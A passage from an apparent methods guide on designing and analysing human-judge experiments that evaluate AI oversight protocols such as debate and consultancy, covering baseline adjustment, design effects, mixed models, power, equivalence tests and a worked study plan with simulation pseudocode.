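In the randomised comparison, people with the cheap AI improved by 0.63 less than those with no AI. Wu and colleagues report a one-sided *p* < 0.10. The two-sided p-value is about 0.20, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.6 to +0.3. The three groups had similar starting scores (*p* = 0.82), so baseline adjustment would give nearly the same estimate. The clearest randomised result is that the cheap-AI group was slower in the final phase, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 seconds for the no-AI group (*p* = 0.01),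 with about the same accuracy.

These results estimate the effect of being offered an AI at a certain price, whether or not people use it. One flaw is that the researchers excluded eight people whose reported AI use did not match the logs, a mismatch that could only happen in the groups with an AI.

The paper's abstract emphasises a different comparison, between people who requested help and those who never did. Those who requested help did worse afterwards, placing 3.42 objects per minute in the final phase, compared with 3.86 for the others. The published averages imply that the two groups had started at about 2.07 and 2.03 respectively. Because this baseline gap is so small, Lord's paradox hardly matters. The difference between the groups is −0.44 with final scores and −0.48 with change scores, and adjusting for baseline would normally give a figure in between. Based on the spread implied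 by the published tests, the 95% interval for the difference in gains is about −1.3 to +0.3, so even as a purely descriptive result, the difference could be due to chance.

Agreement between the two analyses does not make the comparison causal. The average score nearly doubled during the study, so final scores depended heavily on how quickly people learned, which a test at the start does not measure. People who were slow to work out a strategy may have asked for help because they were stuck, and would then have done worse at the end even without an AI. Also, 42 of the 75 people who never requested help had no AI to ask. Restricting the comparison to people who had one shrinks the difference in gains between those who used it and those who did not from 0.48 to about 0.33.

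Comparing the groups as randomly assigned gives a better estimate. The two groups with an AI improved by 1.48 on average, 0.47 less than the group without one (95% interval about −1.3 to +0.4). About 60% of the people with an AI used it. If having the AI made no difference to people who never used it, the average effect on those who did was −0.47/0.60 ≈ −0.8, with an interval from about −2.2 to +0.6. The data are compatible with both serious harm to learning and some benefit.

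Wu and colleagues also predicted final scores from scores in the middle phase. The predictions were 0.22 too high for people who had used the AI and 0.15 too low for the others. This supports the claim that performance with an AI overstates what people can do alone. It does not show that the AI harmed their learning, because the middle-phase score is not a baseline. The AI had already raised users' scores by then, so a user and a non-user with the same score were probably not equally skilled.

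In a further analysis, people who spent a larger share of the middle phase working without help improved more. The coefficient was 0.125 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.246), but the interval included zero once the model adjusted for the AI's assigned price. Everyone who never requested help counts as having worked alone the whole time, so this analysis partly repeats the earlier comparison. Wu and colleagues describe the result as an association, not a causal effect.

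### Choosing an analysis

Researchers should start from how the groups were formed, because the scores alone cannot show which analysis is right.

| How the groups formed | Likely cause of the baseline gap | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned judges at random | Chance | Baseline adjustment |
| Researchers used baseline scores to decide who got the protocol | The recorded score, including its luck | Adjustment for that same score |
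| Researchers recruited the groups separately or compared existing ones | Lasting differences between people | Change scores if the gap would have stayed the same; report both |
| Judges chose whether to use the protocol | Their first score, or traits such as patience | Adjustment if the score drove the choice; otherwise report both, allowing for measured traits |
| The "baseline" test came after the protocol began | Possibly the protocol itself | If assignment was random, compare final scores without it; otherwise draw no causal conclusion |

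Researchers who report both estimates should also say how much of the baseline gap they would expect to remain without the protocol, and why. If the plausible fraction lies between β and 1 and both estimates favour the protocol by a useful margin, the conclusion does not depend on which estimate is chosen, although sampling error and other differences between the groups still matter. A second baseline test or a second comparison group strengthens the argument.

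No causal conclusion is justified if the two estimates point in opposite directions and nothing about how the groups formed favours one of them. The same applies if the groups might have drifted apart without the protocol, or if people chose the protocol for reasons nobody measured. Adjustment also becomes unreliable when the groups' baseline scores barely overlap, because it then depends on extending a fitted line to scores that one group never had. If the baseline is a single yes/no question and the protocol goes to everyone who answered it wrongly, there are no judges with the same first answer to compare between groups.

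When judges want to choose whether to use the AI, researchers can still randomise who gets access to it and compare everyone with access to everyone without it.

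## Many answers from few judges and few questions

Most of the calculations so far have treated every answer as independent, which overstates the evidence when the same people answer repeatedly. Rahman and colleagues collected 448 debate sessions, but each judge took part in about nine of them. A judge who reads carelessly or distrusts anything an AI writes tends to do so every time, so a ninth answer from that judge adds less information than a first answer from someone new.

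Having few questions creates a similar problem. If a hundred people all judge the same five claims, the experiment shows how well a protocol works on those five claims, but perhaps not on others.

### The design effect

Suppose each judge gives *m* answers, each with variance σ², and any two answers from the same judge have a correlation of *r*. The variance of that judge's average then combines *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances:

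[*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ²]/*m*² = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

If the answers were independent, the variance would be σ²/*m*. The extra factor is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information.

In Rahman and colleagues' debates, *m* was about 8.8. If *r* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 7.8 × 0.1 = 1.78, so the 448 sessions give as much information as about 250 independent ones. Standard errors grow by a factor of √1.78 ≈ 1.33, and the 95% interval for accuracy after a debate widens from 66%–74% to 64%–76%.

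The value of 0.1 is an illustration, since the paper doesn't give the correlation. The correlation would be about that high if judges' true accuracies had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With the standard deviation of 11 points used in earlier examples, *r* would be about 0.05 and the sessions would be worth about 320 independent ones. The formula assumes that every judge gives the same number of answers. If a few judges supply most of the sessions, the sessions are worth fewer independent ones than it predicts.

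Extra answers from the same judges soon stop helping, because the answers of *J* judges are worth at most *J*/*r* independent answers, however many questions each judge answers. If ten clinicians each assess 100 scans and *r* = 0.1, their 1,000 answers are worth about 92 independent ones.

This form of the design effect applies to an average, or to a comparison between different judges. When the same judges use both protocols, their general ability affects both scores and largely cancels out. But some judges may still benefit more from one protocol than others do. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, illustrate this with a pet-food company that tests two recipes on seven cats over 28 days. Some cats eat more at every meal, which favours neither recipe. But some cats also prefer one recipe, and although the company measures 56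 meals, it samples the preferences of only seven cats. A few strong preferences can therefore make one recipe look better for cats in general.

### Questions are also a sample

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that researchers who study language should treat their words and sentences as a sample, as they do their participants. A word can be unusual in ways that affect the result, and a finding about language should hold for words the researchers did not choose. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, extend the argument to materials such as photographs of faces. They report that social psychologists rarely allow for the choice of materials, and that ignoring it can seriously bias the analysis.

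In an oversight experiment, the materials are the questions and any debates or explanations the AI writes about them. Suppose debate raises accuracy by 5 points on average across all the questions researchers might have used, but the benefit varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the experiment uses ten questions, the average benefit on those ten will typically differ from 5 points by 15/√10 ≈ 4.7 points. With a thousand judges, the experiment could measure the benefit on those ten questions almost perfectly, but the 4.7 points of uncertainty about the average across all the questions would remain.

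Using the same questions under both protocols removes differences in question difficulty from the comparison, but not differences in how much the protocol helps from one question to another. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, each judge made only one decision, so repeated answers are not a problem. But all the claims came from ten topics, and the results depend partly on those topics. Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims, though all were about one disease.

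### Intercepts and slopes

A mixed model deals with judges and questions in one analysis. For an experiment in which each judge uses both debate and consultancy, it can take the form

*y* = β₀ + *u*ⱼ + *w*ᵩ + (β₁ + *s*ⱼ)*x* + *e*

Here *y* is judge *j*'s score on question *q*, and *x* is 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy. The average score with consultancy is β₀, and the average effect of debate is β₁. The other terms describe individual differences:

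- *u*ⱼ, the judge's intercept, is how much better or worse than average judge *j* is in general.
- *w*ᵩ, the question's intercept, is how easy question *q* is.
- *s*ⱼ, the judge's slope, is how much more or less than average judge *j* benefits from debate.
- *e* is the remaining noise in a single answer.

The model assumes that the intercepts and slopes come from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates how widely they vary, which allows researchers to draw conclusions about new judges and questions. If debate may help more on some questions than on others, researchers should add a question slope inside the brackets. For answers that are either right or wrong, the same terms predict the log-odds of a correct answer.

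Leaving out the intercepts usually makes real effects harder to detect, while leaving out the slopes can produce false effects, because the model then counts one judge's repeated preference for debate as many independent pieces of evidence. Barr and colleagues simulated experiments with 24 people and 12 or 24 items in which the treatment had no effect on average, but its effect varied across people and items. When everyone saw every item, models with only intercepts gave a significant effect in 44% to 50% of the experiments, compared with about 6% for models with slopes, which is close to the intended 5%. Many of the simulated differences between people were large, so the problem will often be milder in real data.

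Researchers can estimate a judge's slope only if that judge experiences both conditions. When each judge uses a single protocol and answers only at the end, there is no slope to include. In a before-and-after experiment, every judge has scores at two times, even if each uses only one protocol, and some judges may improve more than others. To test whether one group gained more, the model therefore needs a judge slope for time.

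This slope is easy to overlook. In *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, Barr (2013) called earlier advice that Barr had co-written on this point inadequate for such designs. Barr simulated 24 people in two groups, with several answers per person under each of two conditions and the same true average change between conditions in both groups.

| Answers per person in each condition | False positives without the slope | False positives with the slope |
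|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 6% |
| 8 | 27% | 6% |
| 16 | 40% | 6% |

Collecting more answers from each person made the error worse. The model without the slope gave smaller and smaller estimates of the uncertainty in the difference between the groups, although the data still came from only 24 people.

### About 1,700 hours of research

Study 2 by Recchia and colleagues had more judges and more answers per judge than most oversight experiments. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. There were 12 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. In one question, the judges had to choose which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry."

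For each question, the judge gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave new probabilities. The judge then searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the judges, chosen at random, also received research guidance, a list of six things GPT-4 suggested checking. For the funeral sentence, the high-priority items included looking up "klaku" and "krixa", the only words that differed between the two translations.

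Before the experiment, Recchia and colleagues ran simulations and found that 106 people would give 90% power to detect an improvement of 4 correct answers out of 48, or about 8 percentage points. The main test compared the judges' total scores, so each judge counted once. Accuracy was 73% with the guidance and 74% without it (*p* = 0.19).

The published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about −3 to +1 points for the effect of guidance, so this null result rules out the 8-point benefit that the study was designed to detect. The interval is narrow because the judges' scores varied little. Their standard deviation was only 4 to 6 points, whereas the planned power of 90% corresponds to about 13. Most judges may have scored close to GPT-4's own 75% because they usually accepted its answers.

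The interval applies to new judges answering the same 48 questions. The guidance might work better on other questions, since its quality varied. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts assessed whether each suggestion was likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. They approved three or four of the six suggestions for each surgery question, but only one or two for each Lojban question. If the effect of guidance varied between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for new questions of the same kinds would be about −5 to +2 points, which still excludes an 8-point benefit.

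Recchia and colleagues also found that web research made judges in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. They attribute this to confirmation bias, but the evidence about wrong answers comes from only 12 questions, three per subject. Online material about the questions GPT-4 got wrong may itself be misleading, so judges could have become more confident in the wrong answers without favouring the AI. Comparing these judges with people who researched the same 12 questions without seeing GPT-4's answer would help to separate the two explanations.

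### Two p-values for the same difference

Recchia and colleagues also compared how much the two groups improved, measured by the log-odds that judges gave to the correct answer. A gain of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The average gain was 1.00 with the guidance and 1.17 without it. The researchers had planned two analyses of this difference, which gave very different p-values.

| Analysis | People | Difference in gain | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
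|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on each person's average gain | 106 | −0.17 | 0.09 (recalculated) | −0.36 to +0.02 | 0.09 |
| Mixed model | 97 | −0.16 | 0.060 | −0.28 to −0.04 | 0.010 |

The two analyses agree on the size of the difference but not on its uncertainty. The mixed model leaves out nine people who did not answer questions about their background, but this does not explain the disagreement about uncertainty, because a version with all 106 people gave the same pattern. The model's adjustments for professional experience and English cannot explain it either, because in the published equation they raise or lower a judge's scores equally at both times and so do not affect the gain.

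The most likely explanation is that the published equation lacks a slope for judges. It has intercepts for judges, topics and questions, but no term that allows some judges to gain more than others. Recchia and colleagues do not report a version with the slope, so this is an interpretation, but the published numbers support it. The model's standard error would be about right if the judges' average gains had a standard deviation of 0.30, which is roughly what noise in individual answers would produce. The actual standard deviations were 0.46 and 0.51. Real differences between judges, with a standard deviation of about 0.4, would account for the extra spread. Some people may be better at web research, or quicker to move the probability slider to an extreme.

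The variance of the judges' average gains was about 2.7 times what the model implies. With 48 questions per judge, a correlation of just under 0.04 between one judge's gains on different questions is enough to produce this ratio, called the design effect. A correlation that would be too small to matter in a study with four questions per person can therefore change the conclusion of a study with 48.

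The p-value of 0.09 is the more reliable of the two, and it comes from Recchia and colleagues' primary analysis. It is only weak evidence that the guidance reduced the judges' gains, and the researchers do not base their conclusions on the smaller p-value.

The same caution applies to another of their mixed models, which measures only the gain during the web research. In it, judges with guidance gained 0.21 less (*p* < 0.001). If its standard error is too small by the same factor, the p-value would be about 0.03.

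### Simpler analyses

The easiest way to avoid these errors is to calculate one number per judge before testing. This can be the judge's average score if each judge used one protocol, but should be the difference between the judge's two averages if each used both. An ordinary t-test on these numbers then counts each judge once. In Barr's simulations, an equivalent analysis gave false positives about 5% of the time, however many answers each person contributed.

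*How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons* notes that if researchers average over questions, their conclusion may hold only for the particular materials in the experiment. They can check whether it holds more broadly by repeating the analysis with one number per question, such as the difference between the judges' average accuracy on that question with and without the protocol.

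Neither test alone is enough to support a conclusion about both new judges and new questions. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that in extreme cases either test alone can produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Requiring both tests to be significant worked fairly well in Barr and colleagues' simulations, with 6% to 8% false positives overall, but the rate rose when the effect varied strongly between people or items.

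Cluster-robust standard errors are useful in a regression, such as one that adjusts for baseline scores. The estimated effect stays the same, but the software calculates its standard error from each judge's combined errors instead of treating every answer as independent. This allows a judge's answers to be related in any way. With fewer than about 40 judges, the standard errors are often too small unless the software applies a correction. Some packages can cluster by both judge and question.

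Simulation can test almost any planned analysis. Researchers generate thousands of artificial experiments in which the protocol has no average effect, analyse each one as planned, and count the significant results. If far more than 5% of the experiments give a significant result, they should change the analysis. *Understanding Mixed-Effects Models Through Data Simulation* is a tutorial on generating such data with variation among people and among materials.

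In *The pleasure of effort*, a study of muscle activity during easy and hard mental tasks, the researchers dropped the slopes that let each person react differently to difficulty, because the models often failed to fit. To check whether this caused false positives, they replaced the measurements with random numbers from a normal distribution and found a false-positive rate of 5.2% to 5.5%. But if they drew each number independently, as the description suggests, the simulated people all reacted to difficulty in the same way. A model without slopes is correct for such data, so the check could not have revealed false positives caused by dropping them.

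### When a mixed model will not fit

Mixed models often fail on small experiments. The software may not converge, meaning it cannot find a best set of estimates. It may also report a singular fit, typically because it estimates some source of variation as exactly zero. Both problems are common when the data contain too little information for the number of terms in the model.

In Recchia and colleagues' Study 1, each person answered only four questions. The planned models had intercepts for people and questions, but some failed to converge or gave singular fits. The researchers therefore also reported simpler models without those intercepts, which treat all the answers as independent. Averaging each person's four answers would have kept the person as the unit of analysis, with no risk of a failed fit.

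Dropping the slope for the effect being tested is usually the worst remedy, though it is the most tempting. Barr and colleagues recommend first removing less important terms, such as the correlation between judges' intercepts and slopes, or even the judges' intercepts. In their simulations, these reduced models had false positive rates of about 6% to 8%.

Statisticians disagree about how many slopes to include. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, argue that including every possible slope can reduce power, and prefer models that include only the variation the data support. Barr and colleagues found little loss of power in their own simulations, but they simulated continuous measurements such as response times. They acknowledge that models for right-or-wrong answers, the usual outcome in oversight experiments, are harder to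 fit, and that choosing slopes based on the data may be easier to justify for those models.

The dispute matters less than it seems for most oversight experiments, because researchers usually care about one comparison. Barr found that including only the slope for that comparison kept false positives at 5% to 6%. If that model will not fit, testing one average per judge is better than using a mixed model without the slope.

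## How many judges and questions a study needs

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can use the standard errors from the earlier sections to work out how many judges and questions they need. Readers can use the same arithmetic to see what effects a finished study could have detected.

Suppose that two groups of *n* judges use different protocols and each judge answers one question. If accuracy is near 50% in both groups, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/*n*). Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note that power is 80% when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and if the true effect lies another 0.84 beyond that threshold, 80% of estimates will exceed it. The number of judges per group is therefore

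*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*d*²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies and *d* is the difference between them. Near 50%, this is about 3.92/*d*². Baseline adjustment multiplies the number by 1 − ρ², as the last two columns show.

| True difference | Judges per group, final scores only | Adjusted, ρ = 0.36 | Adjusted, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 85 | 63 |
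| 15 points | 174 | 152 | 112 |
| 10 points | 392 | 342 | 251 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 1,366 | 1,005 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many judges. An experiment with 50 judges per group has only a 17% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Judges' answers vary less when accuracy is further from 50%, so detecting a difference between 70% and 80% takes about 290 judges per group, instead of the 392 needed near 50%.

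In Carro and colleagues' study, judges' first and final answers to a single question correlated at 0.36. At that level, adjusting for the first answer reduces the number of judges needed by only 13%.

### More questions for each judge

Asking each judge more questions reduces the number of judges needed much more. With *m* answers per judge, that number is multiplied by [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]/*m*, which is the design effect divided by *m*. The next table shows the results for a 10-point difference, without baseline adjustment.

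| Questions per judge | Judges per group, *r* = 0.05 | Judges per group, *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 392 | 392 |
| 4 | 113 | 128 |
| 8 | 66 | 83 |
| 20 | 38 | 57 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 39 |

These numbers are enough only for a conclusion about the particular questions in the experiment. Detecting a 10-point benefit across all the questions researchers might have used, with 80% power, requires a total standard error of at most 10/2.8 ≈ 3.6 points. In the earlier example with ten questions, the choice of questions alone contributed 4.7 points, so no number of judges would be enough. That experiment would need at least 18 questions with unlimited judges, and considerably more with a realistic number.

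Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether automatic quality scores for counterfactual explanations agree with people's ratings. A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for a model to give a different answer, for example which features would have to differ for a mushroom to be classified as edible instead of poisonous. The 167 participants supplied 2,004 sets of ratings, but the correlation between scores and ratings was limited by the number of explanations, which was only 25 to 30 in each of the three datasets.

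Liedeker and colleagues acknowledge that 30 explanations per dataset give 80% power only for large correlations, of 0.50 or more. They consider that enough for a first investigation, because a score that correlates with people's ratings at less than 0.30 would have little practical use. But by that standard, correlations between 0.30 and 0.50 would be useful, and the study could easily miss them. With 30 explanations, the power to detect a correlation of 0.30 is about 36%. Raising it to 80% would take about 85 explanations per dataset.

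### A "medium" interaction

Detecting an interaction takes four times as many judges as detecting an overall effect of the same size. A 10-point difference in benefit between two equal subgroups therefore takes 1,570 judges per protocol to detect if each judge answers one question. An interaction smaller than the overall effect is more plausible. If debate helps one subgroup by 12.5 points and the other by 7.5, the interaction is 5 points, and detecting it takes about 6,300 judges per protocol.

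Carro and colleagues based their sample size on an interaction. They planned for at least 200 people, 20 for each combination of five protocols with a true or false general belief. Their calculation assumed a "medium" effect (*f* = 0.25), a generic convention from psychology.

For this interaction, *f* measures how much the effect of a judge's general belief varies between protocols, relative to the spread of individual scores. Right-or-wrong answers have a standard deviation of nearly 50 points, so an *f* of 0.25 means that the accuracy gap between judges with true and false beliefs varies between protocols with a standard deviation of about 25 points. This would happen if, for example, the gap were zero under some protocols and 50 points under others. In the published results, judges with true beliefs finished 23 to 29 points ahead under all five protocols. The study was therefore planned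 around a much larger interaction than any in the data.

The calculation also does not cover the comparison that matters most for oversight, between debate and consultancy. The planned 40 judges per protocol would have given 80% power only for a 31-point difference in final accuracy. With the final groups of 92 and 80, the difference has a standard error of 7.6 points, which gives 80% power for a difference of about 21 points. A study of that size would usually fail to detect the advantage of roughly 10 points that the data suggest.

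### Significant results from small studies

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. With a standard error of 7.6 points, an estimate must be at least 15 points from zero to be significant. If debate's true advantage is 10 points, every significant estimate in debate's favour is too large. Gelman and Carlin propose calculating the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect, and the share of significant estimates that have the wrong sign. The next table shows both quantities for groups of 92 and 80 judges.

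| True advantage | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 74% | 23 points | 1.2 | Almost never |
| 10 points | 26% | 20 points | 2.0 | 0.2% |
| 5 points | 10% | 18 points | 3.7 | 4% |
| 2 points | 6% | 18 points | 9 | 23% |

The average significant estimate is close to 20 points whether the true advantage is 2 points or 10, so readers can learn little from it about the size of the real effect. In Carro and colleagues' data, only one of the three analyses significantly favoured debate, and it had the largest estimate, 18.8 points. Choosing among analyses by significance inflates results in the same way as choosing among studies by significance.

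Gelman and Carlin's own example has a similar standard error. A study reported that women's voting preferences differed by 17 points between phases of the menstrual cycle (*p* = 0.035), which implies a standard error of 8.1 points. Polls show that few people change their vote during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points to be at the upper end of plausible true differences. If the true difference were 2 points, the study would have 6% power. A significant estimate would exaggerate the size of the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average and would point in the wrong direction 24% of the time.

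Wickelmaier (2021), in *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests*, calls a significant result from a tiny study a statistical artefact, although people sometimes find such a result especially impressive because they assume only a strong effect could have produced it. Such artefacts are also common. According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), the median power of randomised trials is 13%, and a trial with that power overestimates the effect by a factor of about 2.9 if it reaches significance.

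The calculation depends on a guess about the true effect, which must come from outside the study. Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of plausible values and warn that published estimates are often inflated. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes the value of these calculations for designing or interpreting studies. It favors testing against a minimum effect and reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would have been significant. This requires no guess about the true effect, and here it is 15 points. Anyone who thinks an advantage above 15 points is implausible can tell that a significant result from these groups would be an overestimate. The exaggeration ratio is still useful for judging how large the overestimate is likely to be.

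### No significant difference is not equality

Small studies exaggerate the effects they detect, and they also miss many real ones. Reporting that there was no difference because *p* was above 0.05 is one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature, according to Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. The same p-value can come from a negligible effect or from a large one that the study was too small to detect.

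Carro and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they take a small difference in accuracy as a sign that the benefits of debate transfer to related questions. In one experiment, 89 judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same topic. For example, a judge might read about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges who answered about the claim they had seen debated were 57.6% accurate, and those who answered about a related claim were 58.4% accurate. The difference was −0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −15.0 to +13.3.

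The interval is too wide to support that conclusion. At its upper end, judges do 13 points better on the debated claim than on a related one, which would be most of the 16-point gain that debate appeared to produce. The data are therefore compatible with anything from full transfer to almost none.

Equivalence testing can show that a difference is too small to matter. Researchers first choose bounds, for example ±5 points, and treat any difference inside them as negligible. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true difference of −5 points or lower and the other to rule out +5 points or higher. If both tests are significant, the protocols are equivalent within those bounds. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the bounds gives the same answer. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each one-sided test has a 5% error rate.

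For the transfer experiment, the 90% interval runs from roughly −13 to +11 points, so it does not establish equivalence within ±5 points, or even within ±10. In Study 2 by Recchia and colleagues, the 95% interval for the effect of research guidance was about −3 to +1 points. The 90% interval is narrower, so it rules out a difference of 5 points or more on those 48 questions. Neither experiment found a significant difference, but only Study 2 supports the claim that the difference was small.

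Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the number of people per group for 80% power when the true difference is zero:

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)²/Δ² ≈ 17.1/Δ²

Here Δ is the bound in standard deviations. With one yes/no answer per judge, 10 points is 0.2 standard deviations, so bounds of ±10 points require 429 judges per group, and bounds of ±5 points require 1,713. Detecting a difference of the same size requires only slightly fewer judges.

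Where theory and practice give no guidance on equivalence bounds, Lakens suggests setting them at the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably examine. This is risky for oversight experiments. With 100 judges per group and one answer each, the rule gives bounds of about ±21 points, so two protocols that differ by 15 points could count as equivalent. A better bound is the smallest difference that would change which protocol people use, even though a small study then cannot establish equivalence.

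Even a much larger transfer experiment would need a different comparison, because if both groups finish at about the same accuracy, debate may have helped both equally or helped neither. Judges in the transfer group were 50.6% accurate on a different claim before the debate, so their accuracy rose by 8 points, with a 95% interval of about −4 to +20. Testing transfer properly requires another group that reads a debate on an unrelated topic and then answers the same second question.

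### Power calculated after the result

When a result is not significant, researchers sometimes calculate the study's power from the effect they observed. If the power is low, they argue that the effect may be real and that the study was too small to find it.

Calculating a study's power from its own observed effect adds nothing, because this "observed power" follows directly from the p-value. If an estimate has a p-value of exactly 0.05, the threshold for significance, and the true effect equals that estimate, half of all repeated experiments would give a larger estimate and so be significant. The observed power is therefore 50%. As *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains, any other p-value converts to an observed power in the same way. The difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, 8.9 points with *p* = 0.24, has an observed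 power of about 21%. Every non-significant result has low observed power, so low observed power cannot explain why a particular result was not significant. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) call the approach fundamentally flawed in *The Abuse of Power*.

Gelman and Carlin also make calculations after collecting the data, but they take the effect size from outside the study. The earlier statement that groups of 92 and 80 have 80% power for a 21-point difference does not use the observed effect either, so it would be the same whatever the judges had answered. The confidence interval is more useful than any power calculation for interpreting a non-significant result, because it shows which effect sizes are compatible with the data.

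### What a small pilot can do

A pilot is a small trial run before the main study. It can reveal that the instructions confuse people, that the debates take twice as long to read as expected, or that the software fails to save some answers. A handful of people is enough to find such problems. If a problem affects one judge in five, a pilot with 15 judges has a 96% chance of including at least one who encounters it. Recchia and colleagues paid each person in Study 1 £18.16, so a pilot with 15 judges would cost about £270. A faulty interface could have wasted the nearly £3,500 they paid the full sample of 192.

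A pilot can show whether the questions are far too easy or too hard, but it estimates the pre-post correlation imprecisely. If 20 judges show a correlation of 0.36, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so researchers should plan with a cautious value for the correlation.

Researchers should not use a pilot to estimate the size of a protocol's effect. With 20 judges per group and one answer each, the 95% interval for the difference between groups extends 31 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Promising pilots are also more likely to lead to a main study, so the pilot effects that researchers follow up tend to be exaggerated. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) gives an example from medicine. An early trial suggests that a drug reduces an outcome by 35%, so researchers calculate that the next trial needs only 500 patients. If the true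 reduction is 8%, the second trial will probably not detect it, and people will say that the first result failed to replicate.

The same can happen with debate. A team that sees a 20-point benefit in a pilot would recruit 98 judges per group. If the true benefit is 10 points, the main study has only 29% power.

In a pilot report, a team can claim that the study procedure works and describe how long it takes and what went wrong. The team can also give the estimated effect with its interval, but shouldn't present the estimate as evidence for or against the protocol. If the team changes the questions or the interface after the pilot, it should leave the pilot judges out of the main analysis.

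### A plan for a debate experiment

Suppose a team wants to know whether debate makes judges more accurate than open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. The team first chooses the smallest effect worth detecting. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what result would change practice. Debate gives judges more to read than a single adviser does, and the team decides the extra reading would be worthwhile for a gain of 10 percentage points but not for much less.

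Gelman and Carlin point out that the smallest worthwhile effect may be larger than the true one, which is a weakness of this approach. That is a real possibility here because the existing estimates of about 10 points come from comparisons with ordinary consultancy, and open consultancy is harder to beat. The team should therefore also calculate what the study could show if the true advantage were 5 points or zero.

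Each judge first answers ten short questions alone. The later questions are different, so no judge has an earlier answer to defend. The software ranks the judges by their baseline scores, pairs adjacent judges, and randomly assigns one of each pair to debate and the other to open consultancy. Each judge then answers eight questions with help from the assigned protocol. These questions come from a pool of 48, and each appears equally often under both protocols.

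The remaining choice is the number of judges. The plan assumes that true ability varies between judges with a standard deviation of 11 points, which makes *r* about 0.05, and that debate's benefit varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. A judge's average over eight answers then has a variance of 2,500 × 1.35/8 ≈ 422 squared points. The correlation between baseline and final scores is about 0.32, so adjustment multiplies this variance by 0.90. With 100 judges per protocol, the squared standard error is

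2 × 422 × 0.90/100 + 15²/48 ≈ 7.6 + 4.7 = 12.3

The first term comes from the judges and the second from the questions. The standard error is √12.3 ≈ 3.5 points, which gives about 81% power for a 10-point advantage. If the two protocols are equally good, the study has a 77% chance of showing that they are equivalent within ±10 points. But if the true advantage is 5 points, the power is only 30%. Detecting a 5-point advantage with 80% power would take about 450 judges per protocol and 150 questions.

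The plan also has low power on the questions the adviser gets wrong, where oversight matters most. If the adviser is wrong on a quarter of the questions, only 12 can show whether debate helps people catch its errors, and on those 12 the study has 80% power only for differences of about 19 points or more. The team could write more questions that the adviser gets wrong, but raising their share would make open consultancy less trustworthy and change the comparison.

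A session lasts about 84 minutes at Recchia and colleagues' median pace of 18 minutes for the tutorial and 7 minutes per assisted question, allowing a minute for each baseline question. At £15 an hour, 200 judges would cost £4,200 before platform fees. If each judge answered only one assisted question, the study would need about 620 judges per protocol for the same power. It would cost about £8,100 despite the much shorter sessions, mainly because every judge must complete the tutorial.

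A simulation under the same assumptions can check the plan before the team spends this money.

```
repeat 5,000 times:
    create 48 questions, each with
        an easiness (mean 0, SD 10 points)
        a benefit from debate (mean 10, SD 15 points)
    create 200 judges, each with an ability (mean 0, SD 11 points)

    for each judge:
        baseline = share correct on 10 unaided questions,
                   each with chance 50% + ability

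    rank judges by baseline and pair neighbours
    in each pair, randomly assign one judge to debate
        and the other to open consultancy

    for each judge, for each of 8 questions from the pool:
        chance = 50% + ability + easiness
        if the judge uses debate: add the question's benefit
        limit chance to between 2% and 98%
        draw a right or wrong answer with that chance

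    regress answers on protocol, baseline and question,
        clustering standard errors by judge and by question
    save the estimated effect of debate and its p-value

power        = share of runs with p < 0.05
exaggeration = average size of significant estimates / 10
wrong sign   = share of significant estimates below zero
```

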